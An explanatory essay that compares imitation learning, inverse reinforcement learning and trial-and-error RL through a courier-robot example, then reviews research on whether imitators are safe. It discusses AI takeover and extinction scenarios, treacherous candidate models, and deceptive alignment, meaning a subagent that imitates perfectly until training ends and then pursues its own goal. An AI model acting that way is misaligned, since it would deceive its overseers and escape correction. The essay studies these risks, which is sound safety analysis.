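# Learning from recorded behaviour and learning by trial and error: what each assumes about its data, and what that means for knowing and controlling a system's goals

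## Three ways to learn behaviour and the data each one needs

Imitation learning, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and trial-and-error reinforcement learning (RL) are three ways to train a machine to choose actions. In imitation learning, the machine learns to copy someone else's recorded behaviour. In IRL, it uses the same kind of record to infer what that person was trying to achieve. In RL, it acts for itself and receives a reward, a number measuring how well it did, so it needs no record of anyone else's behaviour.

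Engineers have used these methods for decades and often combine them. ALVINN, a neural network from 1988, learned to steer a van by copying a human driver. The Go program AlphaGo started from records of human games and then learned from its own wins and losses. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give two separate reasons for starting from recorded behaviour. One is that sometimes nobody can write down a reward for what they want, such as good driving or a helpful answer. The other is that a reward is sometimes easy to state but very hard to obtain by chance, as when a program tries to win at Go by playing random moves.

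The choice of method determines what data the engineers must collect. It also affects how much they can know about the finished system's goals and how they might change them, because inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) produces an explicit statement of a goal, while the other two methods produce only behaviour.

### Histories, policies and returns

At each step, a learner picks an action, such as turning a wheel or writing a word, and then receives a percept, which is whatever comes back from the world, such as a camera image or a user's reply. Many authors call a percept an "observation". With $a_1$ for the first action and $o_1$ for the percept that follows it, a run is a string $a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 a_3 o_3 \dots$. The history at step $t$ is everything that came before it, $h_{<t} = a_1 o_1 \dots a_{t-1} o_{t-1}$.

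A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history, written $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$. The environment is the matching rule on the other side: it gives the probability of each percept, $\mu(o_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$, after a history and an action. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, set up the problem in this way, with one extra symbol at each step to mark who picked the action, because their learner can hand a decision back to the person it imitates. The probability of a whole run is the product of the two rules over all its steps:

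$$P(a_1 o_1 \dots a_T o_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})\, \mu(o_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$$

Training changes only $\pi$. But $\pi$ appears at every step of the product, so changing the policy also changes the histories it acts on. For example, a driver who turns left sees different streets from one who turns right.

Much of the literature uses a state $s_t$ instead of a history. A state summarises the situation and contains everything relevant to what happens next. The two vocabularies are compatible because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, one can always treat the whole history as the state.

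That leaves the reward. A reward function is a rule that scores states, actions or whole histories with a number, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much late rewards count. In an example from Sun and van der Schaar, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) is worth as much as a correct answer of 300 tokens if $\gamma$ is 1, but less if $\gamma$ is smaller. The aim in RL is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over the runs that the policy itself produces.

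### A courier robot

The differences are easier to see in an example where a robot has to carry a parcel to a door. It can follow the pavement, which takes four steps, or cut across a flower bed, which takes two. The designers set a reward of −1 for each step and +10 for arrival, with no discounting. The pavement has a return of −4 + 10 = 6, and the flower bed has a return of −2 + 10 = 8. The designers would rather the robot didn't trample the flowers, but they included no penalty for it in the reward.

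They also have a record of a human courier who made the same delivery 100 times. The courier took the pavement 95 times and crossed the flower bed the other five, but the record doesn't include the reasons.

The robot's only real decision is which route to take, so the probability $p$ that it takes the pavement describes its policy. Its expected return under the written reward is $6p + 8(1-p) = 8 - 2p$.

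### What goes in and what comes out

The table sets out the three methods along with two intermediate cases, offline RL and learning from comparisons.

| Method | What the learner receives | What it outputs | Result for the courier robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | Someone else's actions and the histories before them, without reward | A policy that acts as that person would | Pavement in 95% of deliveries |
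| Inverse RL | The same record, plus a model of how goals produce behaviour | A reward function | A reward in which crossing the flowers has a cost |
| Trial-and-error RL | Its own actions, the percepts that follow, and rewards | A policy with a high return | Flower bed every time |
| Offline RL | A fixed log of actions, usually someone else's, with rewards | The best policy that the log supports | Flower bed every time, if the log includes some crossings |
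| Learning from comparisons | A person's judgements about which of two outputs is better | A reward function, and usually a policy trained on it | Whichever route the judge prefers |

Imitation learning needs a demonstrator, the person or system whose actions are in the record. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the history. The learner picks the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable, which is the one that maximises the average of $\log \pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$ over the record. For the courier this means maximising $95 \log p + 5 \log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of taking the pavement. The slope of that expression, $95/p - 5/(1-p)$, is zero at $p = 0.95$. So the cloned robot takes the pavement 95 times in 100, as the human did, and its expected return under the written reward is 6.1. The calculation doesn't use the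 written reward or the reason for the courier's habit.

IRL learns from the same record as imitation learning, which pairs each situation with an action. Imitation learning returns the observed policy, while IRL returns the reward function that the person seemed to be maximising, which need not be their true reward function (Chan, Curth and van der Schaar, 2022, *Inverse Online Learning*). To infer a reward from actions, the learner needs a model of how goals produce behaviour. In Chan and colleagues' own model, which they apply to decisions about whether to accept a donor liver, people choose whatever they believe at that moment will turn out best, even if the belief is mistaken and later changes.

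A courier who wanted only what the written reward measures, and who always picked the better route, would cross the flower bed every time. The record contains only five crossings, so an IRL learner has to look for another reward function, such as the written reward with an added penalty for stepping on the flowers. Any penalty above 2 makes the flower bed's return lower than the pavement's 6. The model of behaviour must then account for the five crossings, for instance by allowing that people sometimes pick the worse option. IRL produces a reward function, so the engineers must still find a policy that scores well on it before the robot can move.

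Trial-and-error RL does without the human's record. The robot tries routes, collects rewards and shifts towards whatever scored well. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online book on training language models, gives the general shape of one common family of update rules:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, w_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_{<t})$$

$\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the policy, and $\eta$ is a small step size. The gradient term is the direction of change in $\theta$ that makes action $a_t$ more likely, and the weight $w_t$ measures how good the action was, often relative to the average. Suppose the robot starts by picking routes at random, so that $p = 0.5$ and the average return is 7. A trip along the pavement scores 6, which is below average, so the update makes that route less likely. A trip across the flowers scores 8,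 so the update makes that route more likely. After enough updates, $p$ falls towards 0 and the expected return rises towards its maximum of 8.

Behavioural cloning fits the same formula if $w_t$ is set to 1 and the actions come from the demonstrator's record rather than the learner's own attempts. The two methods can therefore use the same network and much of the same code. They differ in where the actions come from and whether anything scores them.

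In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) describe this as a difference between learning from data and learning from experience. A system that learns from data minimises its average error on examples from a fixed distribution, which its predictions don't affect. When a system learns from experience, its score is averaged over sequences of events that its policy helps to bring about, so it can raise the score by changing what happens. In their formalism, learning from data is the special case of learning from experience in which the learner's answers have no effect on what it encounters next.

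### Logged rewards and comparisons

Some data falls between these types. Hospital records, for example, include patients' outcomes as well as their treatments, but no hospital would let a half-trained program experiment on patients to collect more data. Offline RL is the attempt to learn a good policy from a fixed log like this, using the recorded rewards but no new interaction.

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish offline RL from on-policy and off-policy RL. In on-policy RL, the learner updates its policy with data that the current policy has just produced. In ordinary off-policy RL, it also reuses data from its older policies while continuing to collect more. In offline RL, it learns from a fixed dataset, possibly collected by an unknown policy, and doesn't interact with the world until training is over. The aim is still the highest return,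 so the learner has to do something different from what the dataset contains, ideally by recombining parts of it. Levine and colleagues give the example of a cooking robot that has made one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers, and can probably work out how to make one with onions and carrots.

This means that an offline learner has to answer "what if" questions. It also has to cope with distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those it meets when it acts. Suppose the courier's record came with the written rewards attached: 95 returns of 6 and five returns of 8. An offline learner could conclude from those five trips that the flower bed is better. If the human had taken the pavement all 100 times, the log would contain no evidence about what crossing the flowers is worth, and the learner could only guess. (Levine and colleagues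 set this problem aside by assuming that the log covers the good options well enough.)

Comparisons are the other intermediate case. A person looks at two of the learner's outputs and says which is better, without scoring either. The actions are the learner's own, as in trial and error, but the learner has to infer the reward, as in IRL. This usually takes a reward model, a second network trained to predict the person's choices. The reward model scores each output, and in the standard method a formula turns the two scores into the probability that a person prefers one of them. Comparisons are easy to give. Someone who watches the robot make one delivery by each route can pick the pavement without deciding how many points a flower is worth. But the choice may not show how strong the preference is. AI companies pay people to make such comparisons. In the system card for its model Claude Fable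 5, Anthropic (2026) lists preference selection among its crowd workers' tasks.

### Where language models fit

A language model is a policy in the sense above. Sun and van der Schaar define the state as the text so far, the action as the next token, and the next state as the old text with the new token added to the end. Given "The color of the sky", the model might pick "is" and then "blue". While the model is writing, the environment only appends each token to the text. Percepts in the fuller sense arrive when a user replies or a software tool returns a result. Every part of this setup is known except the reward, which has to come from somewhere else.

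The usual stages of training a language model use all three methods. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of an enormous body of text, is imitation, with the writers of the text as demonstrators. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is also imitation, since it continues the same prediction task on a smaller collection of prompts and good responses. Training on human preferences, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), infers a reward and then optimises it. In the standard recipe, as described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the fine-tuned model writes several responses to a prompt, people rank them, a reward model learns to predict the rankings, and RL then tunes the language model to score well with the reward model. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) is trial and error, in which the model writes an answer and a program checks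 it. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, says that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste as scored by a learned model, and RLVR teaches judgement as checked by a program, such as a unit test for code.

Some variants fall between these categories. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model or a round of RL. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark paper, describes a family of models trained with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Only the last stage used RL, with a fixed rule instead of a learned judge.

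SFT and RL need different data even when they work on the same problems. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) applied both to a small language model, using a set of mathematics questions with worked solutions. For SFT, the model trained on those solutions. For RL, it wrote its own solutions and earned a reward for a correct final answer, with a further reward for keeping to the right format. RL training did not use the worked solutions.

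Companies differ in whom their models imitate. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes pretraining on 30 trillion tokens of human-generated material and an effort to exclude text by other AI systems. The model then began RL without having seen any step-by-step reasoning from a reasoning model, and learned from feedback on tasks and signals about human preferences and safety. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens from a broader mixture of sources, including web text, examples of office work made with experienced professionals, and synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The summary does not divide the data by training stage, but some of the examples GPT-6 Astra learned to imitate probably came from earlier models rather than people.

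### Measuring how far a policy has moved

When engineers apply reward training to an imitative policy, they call the starting point the base policy (or the reference policy), and they often want to know how far training has moved away from it. The usual measure is the KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

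This quantity is the average, over outcomes drawn from $P$, of how much more likely each outcome is under $P$ than under $Q$, measured on a logarithmic scale. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

The courier robot has just two outcomes, which keeps the sums short. Let the base policy $B$ be the cloned one, with probabilities 0.95 for the pavement and 0.05 for the flower bed. Let $N$ be the policy after some reward training, now at 0.5 and 0.5. With natural logarithms,

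$$\mathrm{KL}(N \,\|\, B) = 0.5 \log \frac{0.5}{0.95} + 0.5 \log \frac{0.5}{0.05} \approx 0.83$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(B \,\|\, N) = 0.95 \log \frac{0.95}{0.5} + 0.05 \log \frac{0.05}{0.5} \approx 0.49$$

The two numbers differ, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, and we have to specify its direction. If further training leaves the robot crossing the flower bed every time, $\mathrm{KL}(N \,\|\, B)$ is $\log(1/0.05)$, or about 3.0, but $\mathrm{KL}(B \,\|\, N)$ is infinite because $B$ often takes a route to which $N$ gives zero probability.

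Both directions of the divergence are used in practice. Behavioural cloning minimises the divergence from the record to the learner's policy, which is why the cloned robot ends up at exactly 0.95. The KL penalty that RLHF commonly uses to keep a model near its base policy measures the divergence from the new model's policy to the base policy. As Lambert describes it, a frozen copy of the base model scores text the new model has generated, so the average is over the new model's outputs.

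## The case for imitating people

The cloned courier robot takes the pavement in 95 deliveries out of 100 because the human courier did. If copying works this well in general, an imitator should be about as dangerous as the person it copies. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind apply this idea to an extreme case, in which an AI system takes control of humanity and then causes or allows human extinction. They argue that a sufficiently capable RL agent might do this, and that a system trained to imitate people very likely wouldn't.

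### What no person has done

They argue that a machine that took control of humanity and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a person, and anyone could tell the two apart. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would then accept extinction. An imitator is trained to be indistinguishable from its demonstrator, and a more capable one should get closer to this, whereas an RL agent is trained to get high reward by any means that works.

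Cohen and Hutter conclude that it would be very surprising for an advanced imitator to cause extinction, and that anyone who predicts this should have to justify every step of the argument. They also conclude that regulators should restrict long-term planning agents without putting the same burden on imitation learners.

The argument covers systems that learn only by copying people. Today's language models learn by copying text during pretraining, but some of that text comes from other models, and reward training follows. The argument therefore applies, at most, to an early stage of their training.

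The argument's weakest point is probably its appeal to history. When Vasco Grilo (2024) posted a preprint of the article to the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett commented that he agreed with the conclusion but not the reasoning. Barnett wrote that people have failed to take over the world because they couldn't, so we have "zero data" on what a person would do with that much power. He expected imitators to be safe because copying humans would not make them enormously powerful, but he thought it unwise to rely on their weakness for safety in the long run.

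Grilo replied that few people want that much power. Someone who receives $10 million will usually invest it rather than gamble on reaching $10 trillion, and a good imitator would share this attitude. People also tend to gain power gradually, so an imitator that gained it suddenly would already be departing from how people behave. Barnett answered that people gain power slowly because they lack the ability, not the desire, to gain it faster. Barnett would have been surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent, given the chance.

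Neither of them had data, but the objection weakens the half of the argument about control more than the half about extinction. Barnett was also "pretty confident" that the vast majority of people wouldn't want human extinction, so that half mostly survives. But an imitator learns from recorded situations, and no record includes a person with power over everybody else, so a perfect score on the training data would not show what the imitator would do with that power. The best defence is Grilo's point that an imitator would have to get there gradually, first passing through many recorded situations and behaving in them as people do. This defence works only if people's ordinary behaviour, carried out by a machine with different abilities, doesn't lead to that power anyway.

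Another commenter, Geoffrey Miller, pointed out that some people do want mass death or human extinction, and that a machine could imitate them. Grilo replied that such people can't afford to train the leading models, citing a cost of $630 million for Google's Gemini, and that leading models imitate people in general. Grilo may be right about who trains the models, but a language model learns from everyone who wrote its training text, including malicious people, and which of them it imitates depends partly on the text it has to continue.

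### An imitator that asks for help

The argument so far applies to an imitator that already imitates well. A learner makes mistakes before then, and one mistake can lead to situations that the record doesn't cover, where more mistakes follow. Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator and proved a result that covers its whole lifetime, including the start, when it knows nothing about the demonstrator. It never stops training, and it can hand any decision back to the demonstrator.

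The imitator starts with a collection $\Pi$ of candidate policies, each a hypothesis about how the demonstrator behaves. In principle this could be every program that computes a policy in linear time. Each candidate $\pi$ has a prior weight $w(\pi)$, and the weights add up to 1. Shorter programs might get more weight, for example. Whenever the demonstrator picks an action, the imitator multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability which that candidate gave to the action, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. The result is the posterior:

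$$w_t(\pi) = \frac{1}{Z_t}\, w(\pi) \prod_{k \in D_t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})$$

Here $D_t$ is the set of steps before $t$ at which the demonstrator chose the action, and $Z_t$ is the number that makes the weights add up to 1. $D_t$ excludes the steps at which the imitator chose, because those choices are not evidence about the demonstrator.

Next, the imitator ranks the candidates by posterior weight and keeps the leading ones. The candidate in place $n$ stays in the set if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight of the candidates ranked from first place down to its own:

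$$w_t(\pi_n) \ge \alpha \, \bigl( w_t(\pi_1) + \dots + w_t(\pi_n) \bigr)$$

The engineers choose $\alpha$. A smaller $\alpha$ keeps more candidates.

For each action, the imitator then finds the lowest probability that any remaining candidate gives it, and takes the action with that probability. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1 because the candidates disagree. With the leftover probability, which Cohen and colleagues write as $\theta_q$, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

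The courier robot shows how this works. Suppose it has three candidates for the human courier's policy:

| Candidate | Posterior weight | Probability of pavement | Probability of flower bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.299 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With $\alpha = 0.01$, candidate C drops out because its weight is a thousandth of the total. The lowest remaining probabilities are 0.90 for the pavement and 0.05 for the flower bed, so the robot asks for help the other 5% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.0005$, C stays in, so the lowest probability for the pavement falls to 0.50 and the robot asks for help 45% of the time.

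Taking the minimum makes the design cautious. If A is the truth and remains in the set, the robot can't choose any action by itself more often than the courier would, because A's probability is one of the numbers in the minimum. Asking makes crossing the flowers slightly more likely, since the courier sometimes picks the flower bed when asked. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the total probability of crossing is 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0525, against the courier's 0.05. In general, the probability of an action at any single step is at most $1 + \theta_q$ times the demonstrator's, so if the imitator rarely asks, events stay close to what the demonstrator would have caused.

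An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages its candidates' predictions instead. If a candidate with a weight of 0.3 predicted that the courier would throw the parcel in a pond, the average would give that action a probability of at least 0.3. Under the minimum rule, the robot asks if even one candidate's prediction differs from the rest. The courier then delivers the parcel as usual, and the candidate that predicted the pond loses its weight.

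### What the theorems say

Cohen and colleagues prove five main results. All of them assume that the demonstrator's true policy is somewhere in $\Pi$.

The probability that the imitator asks a question falls towards zero, though it might never stop asking altogether. More precisely, the sum of the cubes of this probability over all time steps has a finite expected value. Without this result the others would be trivial, because an imitator that always asked would match its demonstrator perfectly.

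With high probability, the demonstrator's policy $\pi^d$ also stays in the set of leading candidates forever. The chance that it ever drops out is at most $\alpha / w(\pi^d)$, where $w(\pi^d)$ is its prior weight. The engineers should therefore set $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below this weight, which they can only estimate.

If the true model stays in the set, the imitator's action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's. The KL divergence from the imitator's histories to the demonstrator's grows no faster than $t^{2/3}$, where $t$ is the number of steps, so the average per step shrinks to zero. This direction of the divergence heavily penalises events that only the imitator would cause and lightly penalises events that only the demonstrator would cause.

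The last theorem shows that if an event would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, it remains unlikely when the imitator acts. Unlike earlier theory, this result doesn't assume a limit on how bad a mistake can be, which matters if people keep certain events rare because they would be disastrous. Like the result on KL divergence, it requires the environment to respond to an action in the same way whether the demonstrator or the imitator chose it.

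In Cohen and colleagues' toy example, the demonstrator works for a travel agency with three clients. When a client wants a restaurant, the demonstrator answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether it should have a Michelin star. Each client wants a "yes" to each question with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the twelve probabilities allow $3^{12}$, or about half a million, candidate policies. A client quits once some other set of preferences explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than the client's own.

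In 20 runs with $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client ever quit. Counting all steps slightly understates how often it needed help, because clients make requests at only three steps in eight and every candidate agrees on what to do in between. The imitator asked for help with roughly 4% of about 12,300 requests. At step 1,000 of one run, the leading candidates gave probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44 to the same set of answers for one client, and the imitator used the lowest, 0.11.

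This result is far better than the theorem guarantees. The bound on the sum of the cubed probabilities is $|\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\,(24/w(\pi^d) + 12)$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions. With 17 actions and equal prior weights, the bound is about $2 \times 10^{50}$. Even an imitator that asked at every step of the run would reach a sum of only 32,768. The guarantee about rare events is also loose. When an event is very rare, the bound varies inversely with the cube of the size of the logarithm of its probability, so the probability must fall from roughly one in $10^n$ to one in $10^{10n}$ to make the bound a thousand times smaller. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on $\alpha$ unfortunate and don't know whether a better proof would remove it. The theorems prove that this kind of imitator exists, but the evidence that it could be practical comes from a toy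 problem with a small and complete list of candidates.

### What the imitator needs from its data

The guarantees rest on an unusual set of assumptions about data:

- The true demonstrator policy is in the model class. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is infeasible in many real settings, because a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. They hope, without a proof, that a good approximation would do.
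- The demonstrator is available at every step, for as long as the imitator runs, and answers by choosing the action.
- Nobody has to supply rewards.
- The environment can follow any rules at all, including random ones that depend on the whole history, and it never has to restart. Earlier theory assumed repeated episodes, as if a self-driving car that crashed always got a replacement.

Other researchers have varied these assumptions. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), the learner can also consult a mentor, but it receives a payoff at each step equal to the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Its overall performance approaches the mentor's while the rate of questions goes to zero. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) uses recordings instead of a live demonstrator. The learner has an expert's recorded actions from a training environment, plus recordings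 from a new environment that show the states the same expert passed through but not the actions. It stops if it can't act reliably. It is guaranteed to stop rarely in the training environment and to lose little in the new one before stopping. This suits a robot that can safely halt and wait, but not a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

It is less clear how many questions the original imitator would need in a realistic setting. Michael Cohen (2021) presented it on the AI Alignment Forum as a *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the problem that a training process may select a model with a goal of its own. In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a hard case in which only one of $N$ candidates is correct. At each of $N$ decisions, a different wrong candidate disagrees with the rest, so the imitator has to ask every time. The number of questions then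 grows in proportion to $1/w(\pi^d)$. For a realistic model of a human, Christiano put $w(\pi^d)$, the prior weight of the correct candidate, at probably less than $2^{-10^{14}}$, which would mean more questions than anyone could answer.

Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, sketched a rule that needs fewer questions. Let $\epsilon$ be an upper limit on the total prior weight of all malign candidates and $\delta$ a lower limit on the weight of the true one. If the demonstrator's choices are deterministic and there are two possible actions, the imitator can act whenever the candidates for one action outweigh those for the other by more than $\epsilon$, because that action would still lead without the malign candidates. Kosoy estimated that this takes about $\log(1/\epsilon) + \epsilon/\delta$ questions. Christiano accepted the estimate and expected something like $\epsilon^2/\delta^2$ for demonstrators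 who act partly at random.

The difficulty then lies in the ratio $\epsilon/\delta$, the weight of malign candidates relative to the true one. Under a prior that favours short programs, each extra bit of length halves a candidate's weight. Christiano thought that among models a trillion bits long, the intended one could easily be 100 bits longer than a treacherous one, which would make the ratio an unworkable $2^{100}$. Cohen's best guess was that the treacherous model is longer, because it has to compute both the honest answer and when to depart from it. Christiano objected that a short program can sometimes find a good predictor and then run it, so the program can be shorter than the predictor it finds.

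The design can therefore be safe without assuming that treacherous candidates are improbable, but it is practical only if they are not too much more probable than the truth. It also can't be applied directly to neural networks, because standard training produces one network rather than a weighted list of candidates to take a minimum over. Evan Hubinger, also commenting on the post, thought that most of the danger lay in the ways that neural network training differs from perfect Bayesian updating. The later paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) still uses the Bayesian version, as a base policy for reward training.

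### Does copying a planner produce a planner?

People plan, so a machine that copies their decisions accurately may have to plan as well. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger (2019) argues that this could make imitation dangerous. A flexible model biased toward simple explanations should learn an approximation of the process behind human decisions, including the planning. Because the approximation won't be exact, the model might plan toward aims that differ from the human's. For example, a person may look only a limited number of steps ahead, or want more of something only up to a point. A model that learned to plan without those limits might behave very differently. Krueger was unsure how much this mattered, since small errors in imitation might be harmless and engineers might be able to rule out planning-like models in advance.

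Cohen and Hutter reply to a stronger version of the objection, which holds that "accomplish X optimally" is a simpler concept than "accomplish X as a human would", so the imitator learns the former and seizes the world's resources to make sure of X. They point out that a predictor has to account for its whole dataset. A model in which people act like people in most contexts, but optimally in a few special ones, is more complicated than one in which they act like people throughout. Moreover, nobody has ever carried out a task by taking over the world as a precaution. Even very thorough human work, such as spending hours on the wording of a paper, looks nothing like that. If a small edit would turn the imitator's wrong explanation into the right one, training should make that edit.

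This reply is persuasive when the imitator's plans would already look inhuman on the training data, but less so in Krueger's own example. Planning with and without a time limit can lead to the same action in every recorded situation and differ only in an unrecorded one, such as when a machine first gets access to a large amount of money. The data can't correct the imitator there, so the reply depends on human planning being simpler, but planning without limits could be simpler than that. The reply also assumes that training is finished. A neural network might learn planning in general before it learns the human limits on planning, which would make it riskier at some stage of training than at the end.

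Language models are pretrained to imitate human writers, so they give some evidence on the first step of Krueger's argument, mostly from how they write rhymes. To end a line with a rhyme that makes sense, it helps to choose the last word early and write towards it. Earlier research on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku found that the model does this. After a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model internally represented "rabbit" before starting the next line. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

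Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked for the same kind of planning in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, including base versions that had only been pretrained. They measured how a model's internal activity differs between lines with one rhyme sound and lines with another, then added this difference to the activity at the last word of a couplet's first line. The second line then usually ended with the new sound, about as often as the model rhymed without interference. The earlier words in the second line changed too. When the researchers deleted the first line and the final word and had the model fill in the ending again, it produced the planned sound more often than chance, so the earlier words had prepared for the rhyme. The effects were weaker in small models and in base versions, but the researchers found them in every model they tested.

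Other studies found less evidence of planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tested five Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where choosing "an" as the next word depends on anticipating "accountant". The largest model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and the two smallest always chose "a". In couplets, the models carried a rhyme sound forward, but the words before the rhyme did little to prepare for it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, which chose its rhyme only at the last moment. On programming problems, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised. Its base version also planned, but less successfully, which suggests that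 instruction training improved an ability that imitation had already produced.

These teams use different tests for planning, which probably explains part of their disagreement. Still, the experiments support Krueger's claim that systems that imitate planners learn to plan, at least a little and over a few words. They don't support the claim that the plans are no longer bound by human limits, because the goal in each case is a word that a human writer might well have chosen.

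Hanna and Ameisen also suggest why imitation may be relatively weak at producing models that plan. In pretraining, the recorded text supplies the correct earlier words at every step, so a model that failed to prepare for "accountant" still sees "an" before predicting the next word. A model that learns from its own attempts has to continue from the words it produced, even if it prepared badly, and this may encourage planning more strongly. This is a hypothesis, and their experiments didn't compare the two kinds of training.

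### Deceptive alignment

A planner inside an imitator would be especially hard to catch if it imitated well on purpose. Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in 2019 and named it deceptive alignment, though they said only that training might produce such a model. Cohen and Hutter restate it for imitation learning by comparing two models that fit the training data equally well. One simulates how a human would act and outputs the result, while the other contains a subagent, a part of the network with its own goal. This subagent has an accurate picture of its situation, including that it runs on a computer on Earth and that training will alter it if its output differs from what a human would do. It therefore imitates people perfectly until training is over and then pursues its goal.

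Cohen and Hutter first note that the original examples involved RL agents, so the argument needs new support before it applies to imitators, though Hubinger has said that it applies to any kind of machine learning. Cohen and Hutter then make two objections.

One objection is that the subagent would have to represent more than its task requires. Training favours a subagent only if it helps the network predict the next human action. For that task, its model of the world need only cover a single computation, from input to prediction. It does not need to represent a world that continues after the next parameter update, or to regard a later version of the network as "itself". Each of these ideas adds complexity, so a subagent that has both is a less natural outcome than it seems in the story. This objection may be weaker for language models, because their training text includes descriptions of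 how engineers train language models. A network needs much of that information anyway to predict such text, although it may never connect the information with its own outputs.

The other objection is that training would gradually remove the subagent. Another part of the network must work out what a human would do, since the output has to match it. During training, the subagent can only help by approving that answer every time. A constant "yes" would do the same, and the subagent's parameters would be more useful for improving predictions. Because the subagent can only approve or spoil the output, it has almost no control over how each update changes it. If it shares parameters with the part that simulates humans, Cohen and Hutter expect its separate abilities to fade, much as a network trained on both images and sound would lose its skill with sound after further training on images alone.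 They say this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture and nobody knows what future systems will look like.

They also answer four other arguments:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that accurate prediction requires a goal-directed process to decide what to think about, and that this process would seek resources in the outside world; they reply that its choices have only ever affected the computation it belongs to, so the simplest model of those choices leaves the outside world out.
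- Christiano argued in 2016 that a predictor might take seriously the hypothesis that intelligent beings in a simulated universe are broadcasting its data and will insert a harmful error at the right moment; they reply that it is simpler to suppose that the data come directly from a world like ours, without the beings in between.
- In a 2022 short story, Gwern Branwen imagined an imitator of human text that comes to treat its own actions as the origin story of a superintelligence and acts out the ending; they reply that human authors can describe a takeover but can't write a plan that would work.
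- Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that anything able to simulate human means-end reasoning contains a means-end reasoner, which would try to gain control of people; they reply that such a subroutine only computes a plan, and that nothing in the argument shows why the imitator would carry it out.

Cohen and Hutter argue from simplicity in their replies to Krueger, to Christiano and to Yudkowsky's 2008 argument, and in their objection about what a deceptive subagent would have to represent. Each time, they judge a harmless explanation of the data to be simpler than a dangerous one and expect the learner to favour it. No experiment has tested any of these judgements. Cohen and Christiano disagreed about which of two imaginary programs was shorter, and nobody has a way to measure the answer for a large neural network. The claim that training gradually removes a subagent is easier to test, because researchers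 can train a hidden goal into a network, continue with imitation training, and check whether the goal survives.

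## The case for inferring what people want

The courier's record covers one layout, in which the pavement route takes four steps and the route through the flower bed takes two. Suppose roadworks lengthen the pavement route to six or eight steps. The cloned robot has learned how often the courier took each route in the old layout, but not how many extra steps the courier would take to spare the flowers. A robot that had learned how much the flowers mattered to the courier could choose a route during the roadworks, and in other gardens too.

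The main argument for inferring a reward function instead of copying a policy is that the reward function is simpler and transfers better to new situations. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) point out that the whole field of RL presupposes that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A driving policy has to give an action for every arrangement of traffic, whereas a reward function might need only a dozen or so weights, for things like collisions, lanes and the distance to the next car. The same weights still apply when the traffic changes. Abbeel and Ng could drive, but they didn't believe they could write down the weights, so they wanted a machine to learn them from a demonstration.

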